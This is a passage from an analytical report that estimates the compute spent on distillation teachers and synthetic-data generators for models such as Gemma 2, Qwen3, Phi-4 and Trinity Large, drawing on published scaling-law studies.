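If the text is fixed, the developer can run the teacher once, store the probabilities and reuse them. With a teacher ten times the student's size and a student that trains on the text four times, this cuts the teacher's compute from 3.3 times the student's update compute to 0.83 times. If five students of the same size each train on the text once, the teacher's compute is 0.67 times their combined update compute. The developer could also save the probabilities while training the teacher, which already requires a forward pass over every token, but some of them would then come from a partly trained teacher.

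The obstacle to saving a teacher's probabilities is storage. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes about 129 kilobytes for every token of text, or some 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary would take about a megabyte per token, so the 8 trillion tokens used for one of the Gemma models would need about 8,000 petabytes.

Keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens solves most of the storage problem. When Busbridge and colleagues kept the top 128, the student's loss rose by 0.11, a substantial drop in quality. Giving the actual text a weight of 0.3 in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of its value with all the probabilities. At 8 bytes per entry, the top 128 for 2 trillion tokens would take up about 2 petabytes, which is practical for a large company to store.

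### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Google released Gemma 2 in three sizes. It trained the largest, 27B, on 13 trillion tokens of text in the ordinary way. The 9B and 2B models learned from a teacher's probabilities, on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. Small models were already training on so much text that more of it helped little, so Google's stated aim was to teach them more with each token, not to save compute.

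*Gemma 2* describes the teacher only as a large language model. Google hints at its size when explaining a small experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter teacher to keep the teacher-to-student size ratio similar to that of the "target distillation from 27B to 9B". So the 9B model's teacher was probably the released 27B model or one like it. Google doesn't specify the 2B model's teacher. The table assumes the 27B model for both and uses the exact parameter counts of 2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 billion.

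| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's updates | 3.1 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's passes | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Total relative to updates | 72 | 7 |

For the 9B model, the teacher's passes double the compute. Outsiders cannot check these figures from the hardware details, because Google lists the number of chips but not how long they ran.

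Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks from scratch and 67.7 with the teacher. The teacher's pass raised the compute per token from 12 billion operations to 26 billion. With the compute used in the teacher run, Google could have trained the model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, but it does not report a score for such a run.

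A second test allows a fairer comparison. It uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A 400-million-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher reached a perplexity of 17, the same as a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Training the student took 16.4 billion operations per token, including the teacher's pass, while training the larger model took 6 billion. If both were trained on the same amount of text, distillation used nearly three times the training compute to produce a model that is 60% smaller and takes less compute to run.

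Gemma 2's post-training used the teacher again, both to generate most of the example answers and to score answers generated by the students. In the reinforcement learning stage, a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained scored that model's answers. Scoring an answer takes about 20 operations per token for each parameter of the model being trained, while generating the answer and training on it take 8 in total. Counting only the operations of the model being trained would therefore miss about 70% of the stage's compute.

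For Gemma 3 12B, the three figures quoted earlier from *Scaling with Collapse* imply that the assumed teacher's passes add 84% to the student's own compute. That is close to the 75% the simple ratio predicts for a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a 12-billion-parameter student. In September 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute* described distillation as increasingly common in pretraining the best small models.

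### Scoring the student's own answers

A student model trained only on text written by people or a teacher model gets no practice with its own mistakes. When it later writes an answer, one odd choice can leave it continuing from text unlike anything in its training data. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) gives this as the reason for *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token.

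In the simplest version, the score for each token that the student wrote is

score = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most common version. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for a set of likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary. Comparing fewer probabilities moves less data between chips, but the teacher still has to run its forward pass, so the operation count hardly changes.

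The compute adds up as it did for DeepSeek-V4's final model, with the student writing each token and learning from it, and the teacher scoring it:

on-policy distillation ≈ (8 × student parameters + 2 × teacher parameters) × tokens

Storing probabilities doesn't help here, because the student keeps changing and writes new answers at every step.

Reinforcement learning also takes 8 operations per student parameter for each token, if a simple program scores the answers. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the student learns less from each answer, because reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer, whereas distillation gives one for every token. If a 5,000-token answer ends in a wrong number, a teacher can show where it went wrong, but reinforcement learning only marks the whole answer as wrong.

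The teacher's share of the compute looks smaller when measured in chip-hours than in operations. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step with a single 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds. A variant that scored the same kind of answers with three frozen models, totaling 16 billion parameters, took 1,043 seconds. Scoring took four times as many operations, but the step took only 20% longer because generating the answers took up most of the time. A developer who reports only GPU-hours can therefore make a large teacher's compute look negligible.

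The method has spread quickly. Google used it in Gemma 2's post-training in 2024, and Qwen's developers used it for Qwen3 in 2025. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for Qwen3's image-reading version. In 2026, DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V4's final model from its specialist models. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists a report on another 2026 model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, with "multi-domain on-policy distillation" in its title.

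Some developers use self-distillation instead of a separate teacher. A copy of the student scores the student's answers after seeing extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as an option when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. Self-distillation takes 10 operations per parameter for each token, and there is no separate teacher whose training compute has to be counted.

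### Qwen3's small models

The Qwen team released eight Qwen3 models in 2025. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two largest went through full post-training, with several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These were a 32-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. They served as teachers for the other six, which were five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. The small models first trained on answers the teachers had generated, then generated their own answers and learned to match one teacher's probabilities on them.

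The team compared this last step with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on written answers. The comparison used only mathematics and coding questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
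| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the GPU-hours. The team does not say whether the 1,800 hours include the teachers' scoring. If the scoring is left out, the saving is smaller than it looks, although scoring text takes little time compared with generating it. The hours certainly exclude the reinforcement learning that made the teachers good at these questions.

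Distillation took more operations per token than reinforcement learning. Generating a token and training on it takes 64 billion operations for the 8-billion-parameter student. Scoring that token adds another 64 billion if the teacher has 32 billion parameters, but only 44 billion if it is the 235-billion-parameter model, because few of that model's parameters are active. Distillation's overall saving must therefore come from using far fewer tokens, probably between a tenth and a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning did.

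The team also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the share of AIME problems solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025. Reinforcement learning changed neither figure. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each gain is a single problem.

The tenfold saving applies to a small part of the total. The small models had the same pretraining as the large ones, on about 36 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The team does not name its chips. If they ran as fast as DeepSeek's did in V3's pretraining, the 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning would be 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the 1,800 for distillation would be 2.2 × 10^21. Distillation would then have saved about 1% of the compute already used in pretraining.

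Pretraining the teachers took much more compute. By the token formula, the 32-billion-parameter model took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and the 235-billion-parameter model took 4.8 × 10^24. If an 8-billion-parameter student's total includes both, it comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times its own pretraining. Both teachers are also products themselves, and each taught several students, so few people would count all of the teachers' compute toward one small model.

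### Apple's distillation scaling law

Published results on distillation in pretraining used to conflict. Google, Nvidia and Apple reported that it produced better small models, but at least one other group reported worse ones. Busbridge and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the outcome from the sizes of the teacher and student models and the amount of text.

They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and tokens within a set compute budget, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, and the teachers had trained on a different part of the data. The final formula is based on 697 distillation runs, plus 73 ordinary training runs for comparison.

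Ordinary training of a model with N parameters on D tokens gave a loss of

L = 1.220 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452

For a student with N parameters that reads D tokens, the loss after distillation is

L_student = L_teacher + L_teacher^(−c0) × [1 + (L_teacher / (d1 × L))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1) × (2243 / N^0.321 + 24181 / D^0.637)^0.764

with c0 = 2.549, c1 = 522.6, d1 = 1.315 and f1 = 0.090. Here L is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

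The student's final loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket shrinks the gap as the student gets larger or trains on more text, while the other factors widen it as the teacher improves. At first the student still gains from a better teacher, but once the teacher is far ahead of what the student could learn by itself, the gap widens faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training tokens affect the formula only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss.

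The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%. Its one visible flaw is that it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, while some large students in the experiments did better than their small teachers.

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which parts of the compute the budget covers. Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best use of a fixed budget in four cases:

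| What the budget covers | Distillation compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Student's updates | Better up to a budget that grows with the student's size, then no better |
| Updates and teacher's passes | The same pattern, with a smaller advantage |
| Updates and teacher's training | Worse, until the two converge at very large budgets |
| All three | Worse, until the two converge at very large budgets |

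The last two rows are for a single student. With several students sharing one teacher, distillation may take less total compute than ordinary training, but the paper doesn't say how many students that would require. If, for example, training a teacher takes four times as much compute as training one student in the ordinary way, and distillation halves the compute for each student, the savings equal the teacher's training compute after eight students.

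A saving of half may be about right for larger students. In an appendix, Busbridge and colleagues put the saving at roughly a quarter for a 500-million-parameter student and a half for a 10-billion-parameter one. They say these figures apply when the budget covers everything, which contradicts their own finding that distillation always takes more compute in that case. The savings probably apply when the teacher already exists.

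The searches also show how an accounting rule can change what a developer does. When the budget covers the teacher's passes but not its training, the best plan is a small teacher trained on as much text as possible, because it takes little compute to run and its training isn't counted. The optimiser set the teacher's training to the maximum allowed, 10^17 tokens, which is thousands of times more than anyone has used. When the budget also covers the teacher's training, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. For a student of 10 billion parameters or more and a budget of at least 10^25 FLOP, the best plan divides the compute about equally between the student's updates, the teacher's passes and the teacher's training.

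### How far the small-scale results extend

The models in Apple's study are small by commercial standards. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 16 times as many tokens as the study's longest run, and Qwen3's models on 70 times as many. The study measured loss on ordinary web text, and most of its models scored close to chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on school mathematics. It covered only training on a teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect the broad conclusions to hold for training on the teacher's written answers too, but they did not test this.

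Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student in the worked example learns the 405-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Extending the formula to this case gives a loss of 1.90, the same as without a teacher. A weaker teacher, with 40 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, would bring the loss to 1.88, and its passes would take a tenth of the compute. The larger teacher is 32 times the size of the largest model in the study, and the difference in loss is no bigger than the formula's usual error, so the result is a reason to doubt the value of very large teachers, but not a forecast.

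The results of an independent test at a similar scale match much of Apple's account. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table shows some of the teachers, grouped by perplexity, and how much each improved the student over ordinary training.

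| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Improvement in student's perplexity | Improvement on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.8B, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 3.8B, 300 billion tokens | 8.3 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 8B, 80 billion tokens | 8.4 | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | 6.8 | 4.0% | 2.8% |

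As Apple's formula implies, teachers with similar perplexity improved the student's perplexity by similar amounts, whatever their size. The strongest teacher improved it slightly less than weaker ones did, which fits the capacity gap. Benchmark scores did not follow this pattern, and the best benchmark result came from a teacher no larger than the student.

Apple's formula also comes close to some of these numbers, although it was fitted to different text. For teachers with 300 billion tokens, it predicts an improvement of about 3% from the same-size teacher, against 3.3% measured, and 6% from the 8-billion-parameter teacher, against 4.0% measured. It therefore seems to overestimate the benefit of teachers that are much better than the student. The two studies differ on mixing the losses. Busbridge and colleagues found that almost any λ above 0.5 worked equally well, while Lu and Liu generally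 got worse results from the teacher's probabilities alone than from a mixture.

In Lu and Liu's figures, the student's perplexity was 12.2 after training without a teacher on 50 billion tokens and 11.5 after 80 billion, an improvement of 6% for 60% more compute. None of the teachers they tested produced as large an improvement, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher's passes alone added 157% to the compute. A developer with plenty of good text and no other use for a teacher would do better to train for longer. Longer training is not an equal alternative if good text is scarce, as Google believed it was for Gemma 2.

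The nearest equivalent to Apple's study for on-policy distillation is *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026). They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as both teachers and students. They improved each teacher with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then tested all 25 combinations. A better teacher helped until it was about the student's size. Beyond that, the gains levelled off or reversed. The smallest student peaked at 40.8% correct with the 3-billion-parameter teacher and at 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one.

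Every student with a smaller teacher outperformed that teacher, so a developer could run the compute-heavy reinforcement learning on a small model and then use it to teach a larger one. A student with a teacher its own size came within half a percentage point of the result from direct reinforcement learning.

If this held generally, the teacher's passes would never need to exceed a third of the student's update compute. Commercial developers have gone well beyond that. Qwen3's smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, and even the 32-billion-parameter teacher's passes would take about 18 times the student's update compute. Bao and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested only mathematics, so a large teacher may still be worth the extra compute in broader training. A developer that has already built a large model for its customers also has little reason to train a smaller teacher.

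## Phi-4 and other models trained on machine-written text

Gemma 2's small models learned from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining. Other developers pretrain on text written by a model, usually called the generator. Many publish neither the generator's size nor how much of its output they discarded, but the published figures are often enough to tell whether generating the text took much less compute than training the student, or more.

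### How developers make synthetic text

A model that gets the same request a million times soon repeats itself, so developers vary the request by basing it on different topics or source texts. For phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, Microsoft chose 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from them, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). That is about a million tokens per topic. The company PleIAs built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One fine-tuned model wrote questions about each passage, varying the difficulty, the language and the type of user, and a second model answered them with its reasoning written out, according to *It's All Training* (2026).

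In rephrasing, the generator restates an existing document. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hugging Face, used models to turn web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, question-and-answer lists, tables, or tutorials. The facts come from the page, so the generator needs to know less than if it wrote from memory. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by DatologyAI, argues that this makes the generator's size matter less.

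When answers can be checked, a developer can have the generator write several and keep those that pass a test. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this. The team ran generated code against tests. For questions collected from websites, a model wrote several independent answers, and the team dropped the question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or badly worded). For the remaining questions, the team treated the majority answer as correct when selecting solutions. In other datasets, a model criticised its own first answer and wrote a better one.

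Some developers do not filter machine-written text before training on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes 1.17 trillion tokens of data for the later stages of training, and many of the pipelines that produced this data have no verification step.

### The cost of a token that stays in the corpus

Writing a token takes 2 operations per generator parameter, and the tokens that survive have to carry the cost of the ones that don't:

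generation compute ≈ 2 × generator parameters × tokens kept ÷ share kept

If a model writes ten equally long answers to each question, half the questions pass the vote, and the developer keeps one answer to each, then one in twenty generated tokens is kept. Each token in the corpus therefore took 40 operations per parameter instead of 2. If the model writes a draft, a critique and a revision of equal length, and the developer keeps only the revision, the share is one in three.

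The formula counts only the tokens the generator writes, so it is a poor approximation for rephrasing, where the generator also reads the source. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) assume that source and rewrite are equally long and count 4 operations per parameter for each rewritten token. That count is too low when the source is longer than the rewrite. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, which works out at about 5.5 operations per parameter for each rewritten token.

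In the worked example, if nothing is discarded, generation takes more compute than updates when the teacher is more than three times the student's size. With the 4-operation rule, the threshold is 1.5 times.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used an even heavier procedure for Kimi K2. It rephrased factual text up to twice, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025). It cut long documents into chunks and gave the generator each chunk's rewrite as context for rewriting the next. A model then compared every rewrite with its original to check that the information was the same. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) adds that Moonshot rewrote mathematical text in the style of learning notes.

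If all these pieces are the same length and one model does everything, the model reads two chunks, writes one and reads two more for the check. That takes 10 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 for training on it. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so the update compute was about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming that rewrites made up a tenth of those tokens and that the generator was as large as K2, rephrasing would have taken another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17% of the update compute. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, it would have taken under 2%.

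### Phi-4

Microsoft released Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in December 2024. Abdin and colleagues give the composition of its pretraining data, about 10 trillion tokens in all:

| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
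| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The update compute is 6 × 14 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A later stage on longer texts, with 250 billion tokens, added about 2.5%. The reported hardware use is roughly consistent with this estimate. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, enough for about 3.5 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. Training alone would account for 24% of that, which is at the low end of normal utilisation.

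The compute used to generate the machine-written text is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call Phi-4's teacher. The table below gives estimates for three guesses at GPT-4o's active parameters, assuming that GPT-4o wrote all 580 billion tokens in the first two rows of the mixture.

| Generator's active parameters | Every token kept | One token in ten kept |
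|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 (3% of updates) | 2.3 × 10^23 (28%) |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 (14%) | 1.2 × 10^24 (138%) |
| 400 billion | 4.6 × 10^23 (55%) | 4.6 × 10^24 (552%) |

So generation took between a thirtieth of the update compute and more than five times the update compute. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom. If OpenAI published the size of GPT-4o, a tenfold range would remain, because the share of generated tokens that Microsoft kept would still be unknown. Microsoft probably didn't keep every token, since it describes using voting and self-revision. It probably didn't discard 90% of them either, since rewritten web pages need no vote.

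The number of tokens is also uncertain, though less so. Elsewhere in their report, Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic data at about 400 billion tokens rather than 580 billion, and they say that some of the code is synthetic too. If all of it were, the synthetic total would be 1.4 trillion tokens. The table also leaves out all the tokens the generator took as input.

Repeating machine-written text during training greatly reduced the compute needed to generate it. Phi-4 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of this text, over half of its training total, but the corpus contained only about a tenth as many unique tokens. Generating 5.5 trillion unique tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would have taken 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than all of Phi-4's pretraining, even if no generated text were discarded.

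Microsoft had evidence that repeating synthetic text did no harm. It trained smaller models on a fixed set of synthetic text and filled the rest of the training budget with fresh web pages. Models that saw the synthetic text 12 times scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, than models that saw it 4 times and trained on more new web text.

Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% against 74.6%). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0% against GPT-4o's 39.4%. Part of the gap comes from Phi-4's size, since a small model can't store as many facts, but the training text also matters. When Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, it scored 14.8 points lower on trivia questions than the previous Phi model of similar size and 12.1 points higher on coding.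 Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages cut the trivia deficit to 7.7 points.

### Trillions of rephrased tokens

Arcee AI's Trinity Large, released in 2026, used rephrasing on a much larger scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of update compute. Those tokens came from a 20-trillion-token corpus, for which DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 800 billion of code. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, an explainer for non-researchers, puts the generated total at more than 10 trillion.

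The report's account of the data names no generator, and here the generator's size decides the matter. With 8 trillion tokens and 4 operations per parameter:

| Generator | Generation compute | Relative to Trinity Large's updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 9.6 × 10^22 | 7% |
| 41 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | about equal |
| 70 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 170% |

The small generator is the best guess. The web data builds on BeyondWeb's methods, and Roberts and colleagues report that in BeyondWeb's experiments, the benefit of larger generators leveled off near 3 billion parameters. A small model would also make it cheaper for the company to generate 8 trillion tokens.

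Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens, sampled in proportion, so about 15% of the synthetic text probably went unused in this run. DatologyAI still had to generate that text. The higher of the two possible token totals would raise generation compute by a quarter, which makes little difference with a 3-billion-parameter generator.

Niklaus and colleagues note that Nvidia's researchers rephrased two trillion tokens for an earlier corpus, Nemotron-CC. Rephrasing that much text with a 12-billion-parameter generator would take 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on the output once would take the same amount, because the generator has 1.5 times as many parameters as the student.

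### Small and large generators in GPU-hours

Niklaus and colleagues collected the generation time for four public corpora. One is their own FinePhrase, which the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 generated by rephrasing web pages. For comparison, the last column below shows how long an 8-billion-parameter student would need to train on each corpus once, at 40% utilisation.

| Corpus | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours to generate | H100-hours for one training pass |
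|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 16,200 |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 2,700 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 800 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 13,300 |

Generating REWIRE took 26 times as long as the student would need to train on it. For FinePhrase the two times are about equal, which is surprising because the generator is a fifth of the student's size. By the 4-operation rule, generating FinePhrase took 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, only 14% of the student's 2.3 × 10^22. Generation is larger relative to training in time than in FLOP because it used the chips inefficiently, as in R1's reinforcement learning. At these figures the chips ran at about 6% of peak speed for FinePhrase and 9% for REWIRE, or somewhat more if the source pages were longer than the rewrites. Generation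 therefore looks several times smaller relative to training when counted in FLOP than when counted in chip-hours or dollars.

The larger generators used more compute but generally did not write better training text in tests by Niklaus and colleagues. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original web text, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on filtered web text alone scored 13.8. Adding text rephrased by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 raised the score to 15.3, while text from the 27-billion-parameter version raised it to 14.8. With 6.2-billion-parameter students, the scores for the two generators were within 0.2 points of each other. A 4-billion-parameter generator helped only with a complicated prompt that asked the model to plan before rewriting.

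Filtering for well-formed output may not be worth the compute either. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 mathematics rewrites from each of two generators. All of Qwen3's contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Students trained on SmolLM2's text still did better, which the researchers attribute to its variety. 115 of the Qwen3 texts opened with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Discarding SmolLM2's incomplete texts would have raised the compute per kept token by almost half, possibly with no benefit.

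These were short runs on small student models, and rephrasing is the easiest kind of generation. Generating solutions to hard problems still requires a model that is good at solving them. *K2-Horizon* names DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a newer Kimi model, K3, as generators of its fine-tuning data, and reports that they improved the result.

According to *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a blog post about the study, the experiments used over 100,000 H100-hours, about seven times as many as generating the FinePhrase corpus. As with DeepSeek-V3, the research used more compute than most people would quote for the product.

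### Is the compute saved or moved?

Most studies of synthetic data count only the student's training. *It's All Training*, for example, compares models at equal training compute. PleIAs trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The last two got extra fine-tuning so they could answer multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

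Its training updates took about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. SYNTH's main generators were versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so generating 80 billion tokens took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times as much, not counting the compute for processing the input passages. With the same *total* compute, the web models could have been trained more than four times as long. That might not have closed the gap, since the Wikipedia model had already been trained on its corpus 17 times over.

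Niklaus and colleagues also got a much worse result for SYNTH, which scored 10.0 in their tests, compared with 13.8 for the filtered web text. Their benchmarks rely heavily on general web knowledge and require the model to continue a text, while SYNTH consists largely of questions with reasoned answers about a limited set of articles. Both results may therefore be right for the abilities tested.

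Roberts and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, Stanford and the trading firm Jane Street, charged for generation as well. Their total for a student with N parameters and D training tokens is

total = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_rewriter × R × D

where R is the share of the tokens that are rewrites. They trained models on educational web pages mixed with FinePhrase, at eleven values of R from 0 to 1 and budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^19 FLOP. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict the best mixture for larger budgets. The best share for general text rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. Rewriting is a heavy expense for a tiny student but not for a large one, because the rewriter stays the same size.

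They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at the 10^22 scale, with R at 0, 0.32, 0.5 and 1. The predicted mixture performed best. The results below are in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | Web text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 text sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
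| General web text (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |

By the formula above, rewriting added only 1.6% to the compute of the best model. But the formula omits the training of the rewriter, SmolLM2, which took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, eleven times the compute of the model trained on its rewrites. Roberts and colleagues list this omission among their limitations. Producing both models would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, and the second is slightly worse, on average, than the rewriter.

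The results by source also suggest that much of the benefit is distillation. The rewrites barely helped on ordinary prose. They helped most on programming languages, where SmolLM2 had trained on far better data than the web pages contained. SmolLM2's developers had already used compute to learn from that data, and the rewrites probably passed some of the result on, so the compute in this experiment is better described as moved than saved.

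A second experiment avoids the problem. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text. The students had 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and for each one they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same text. They then taught the rewriter to follow instructions, using 7 million tokens of rewrites from a stronger model, too few to pass on much knowledge. Finally, they compared students trained on repeated passes over the original text with students trained on mixtures of originals and rewrites.

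Models trained only on the original text got worse after about three passes over it, while those also trained on rewrites kept improving. At every model size, the best mixture of original text and rewrites beat the best run on the original text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at a compute budget equal to three passes to 71% at a budget equal to 24 passes. At the larger budget, generating the rewrites took about a third of the compute.

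Counting the rewriter's pretraining changes little in this setting. It adds one pass's worth of compute, which is a third of the smallest budget but only 4% of the largest. The gain from rewriting is therefore real, but rewriting doesn't reduce the compute needed. It can help a developer who has run out of good text and would otherwise waste compute on repeating it, but a developer with plenty of text and no rewriter would have less reason to start.

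Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models in more than 100,000 GPU-hours for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a larger study with a different generator. According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, the best mixtures were again about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. The study did not count the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

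### One corpus, many models

Many models can train on the same corpus, so the compute used to generate it can be divided among them. By the 4-operation rule, Llama 3.3 70B used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to write REWIRE, nearly six times the update compute of an 8-billion-parameter student that trains on it once. If a hundred such students share the corpus, each one's share of the generation compute is 6% of its update compute. For FinePhrase, the same calculation would give about 0.14%.

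Roberts and colleagues counted all the compute needed to generate each run's rewrites toward that run, as if nobody else would use them. In the first experiment, though, they generated no rewrites themselves. They downloaded FinePhrase, which Hugging Face had already published, and mixed it into dozens of runs. This used no additional compute for generation, and neither would reuse by anyone else.

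Dividing the compute used to generate a corpus equally among the models trained on it requires knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for a public corpus. Hugging Face can count downloads but not the models that people train afterwards, and each new model would lower the figure for all the earlier ones. A private corpus has fewer users, and its owner can list them. For example, Arcee trained Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, the two smaller models in Trinity Large's family, on the same 10-trillion-token mixture, which reused the data from an older model. The European Union's guidelines also treat public and private synthetic data differently. An outsider who has only a model's weights can't see either kind of corpus.

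## Olmo 3, ScaleRL, Grok 4 and long reinforcement learning runs

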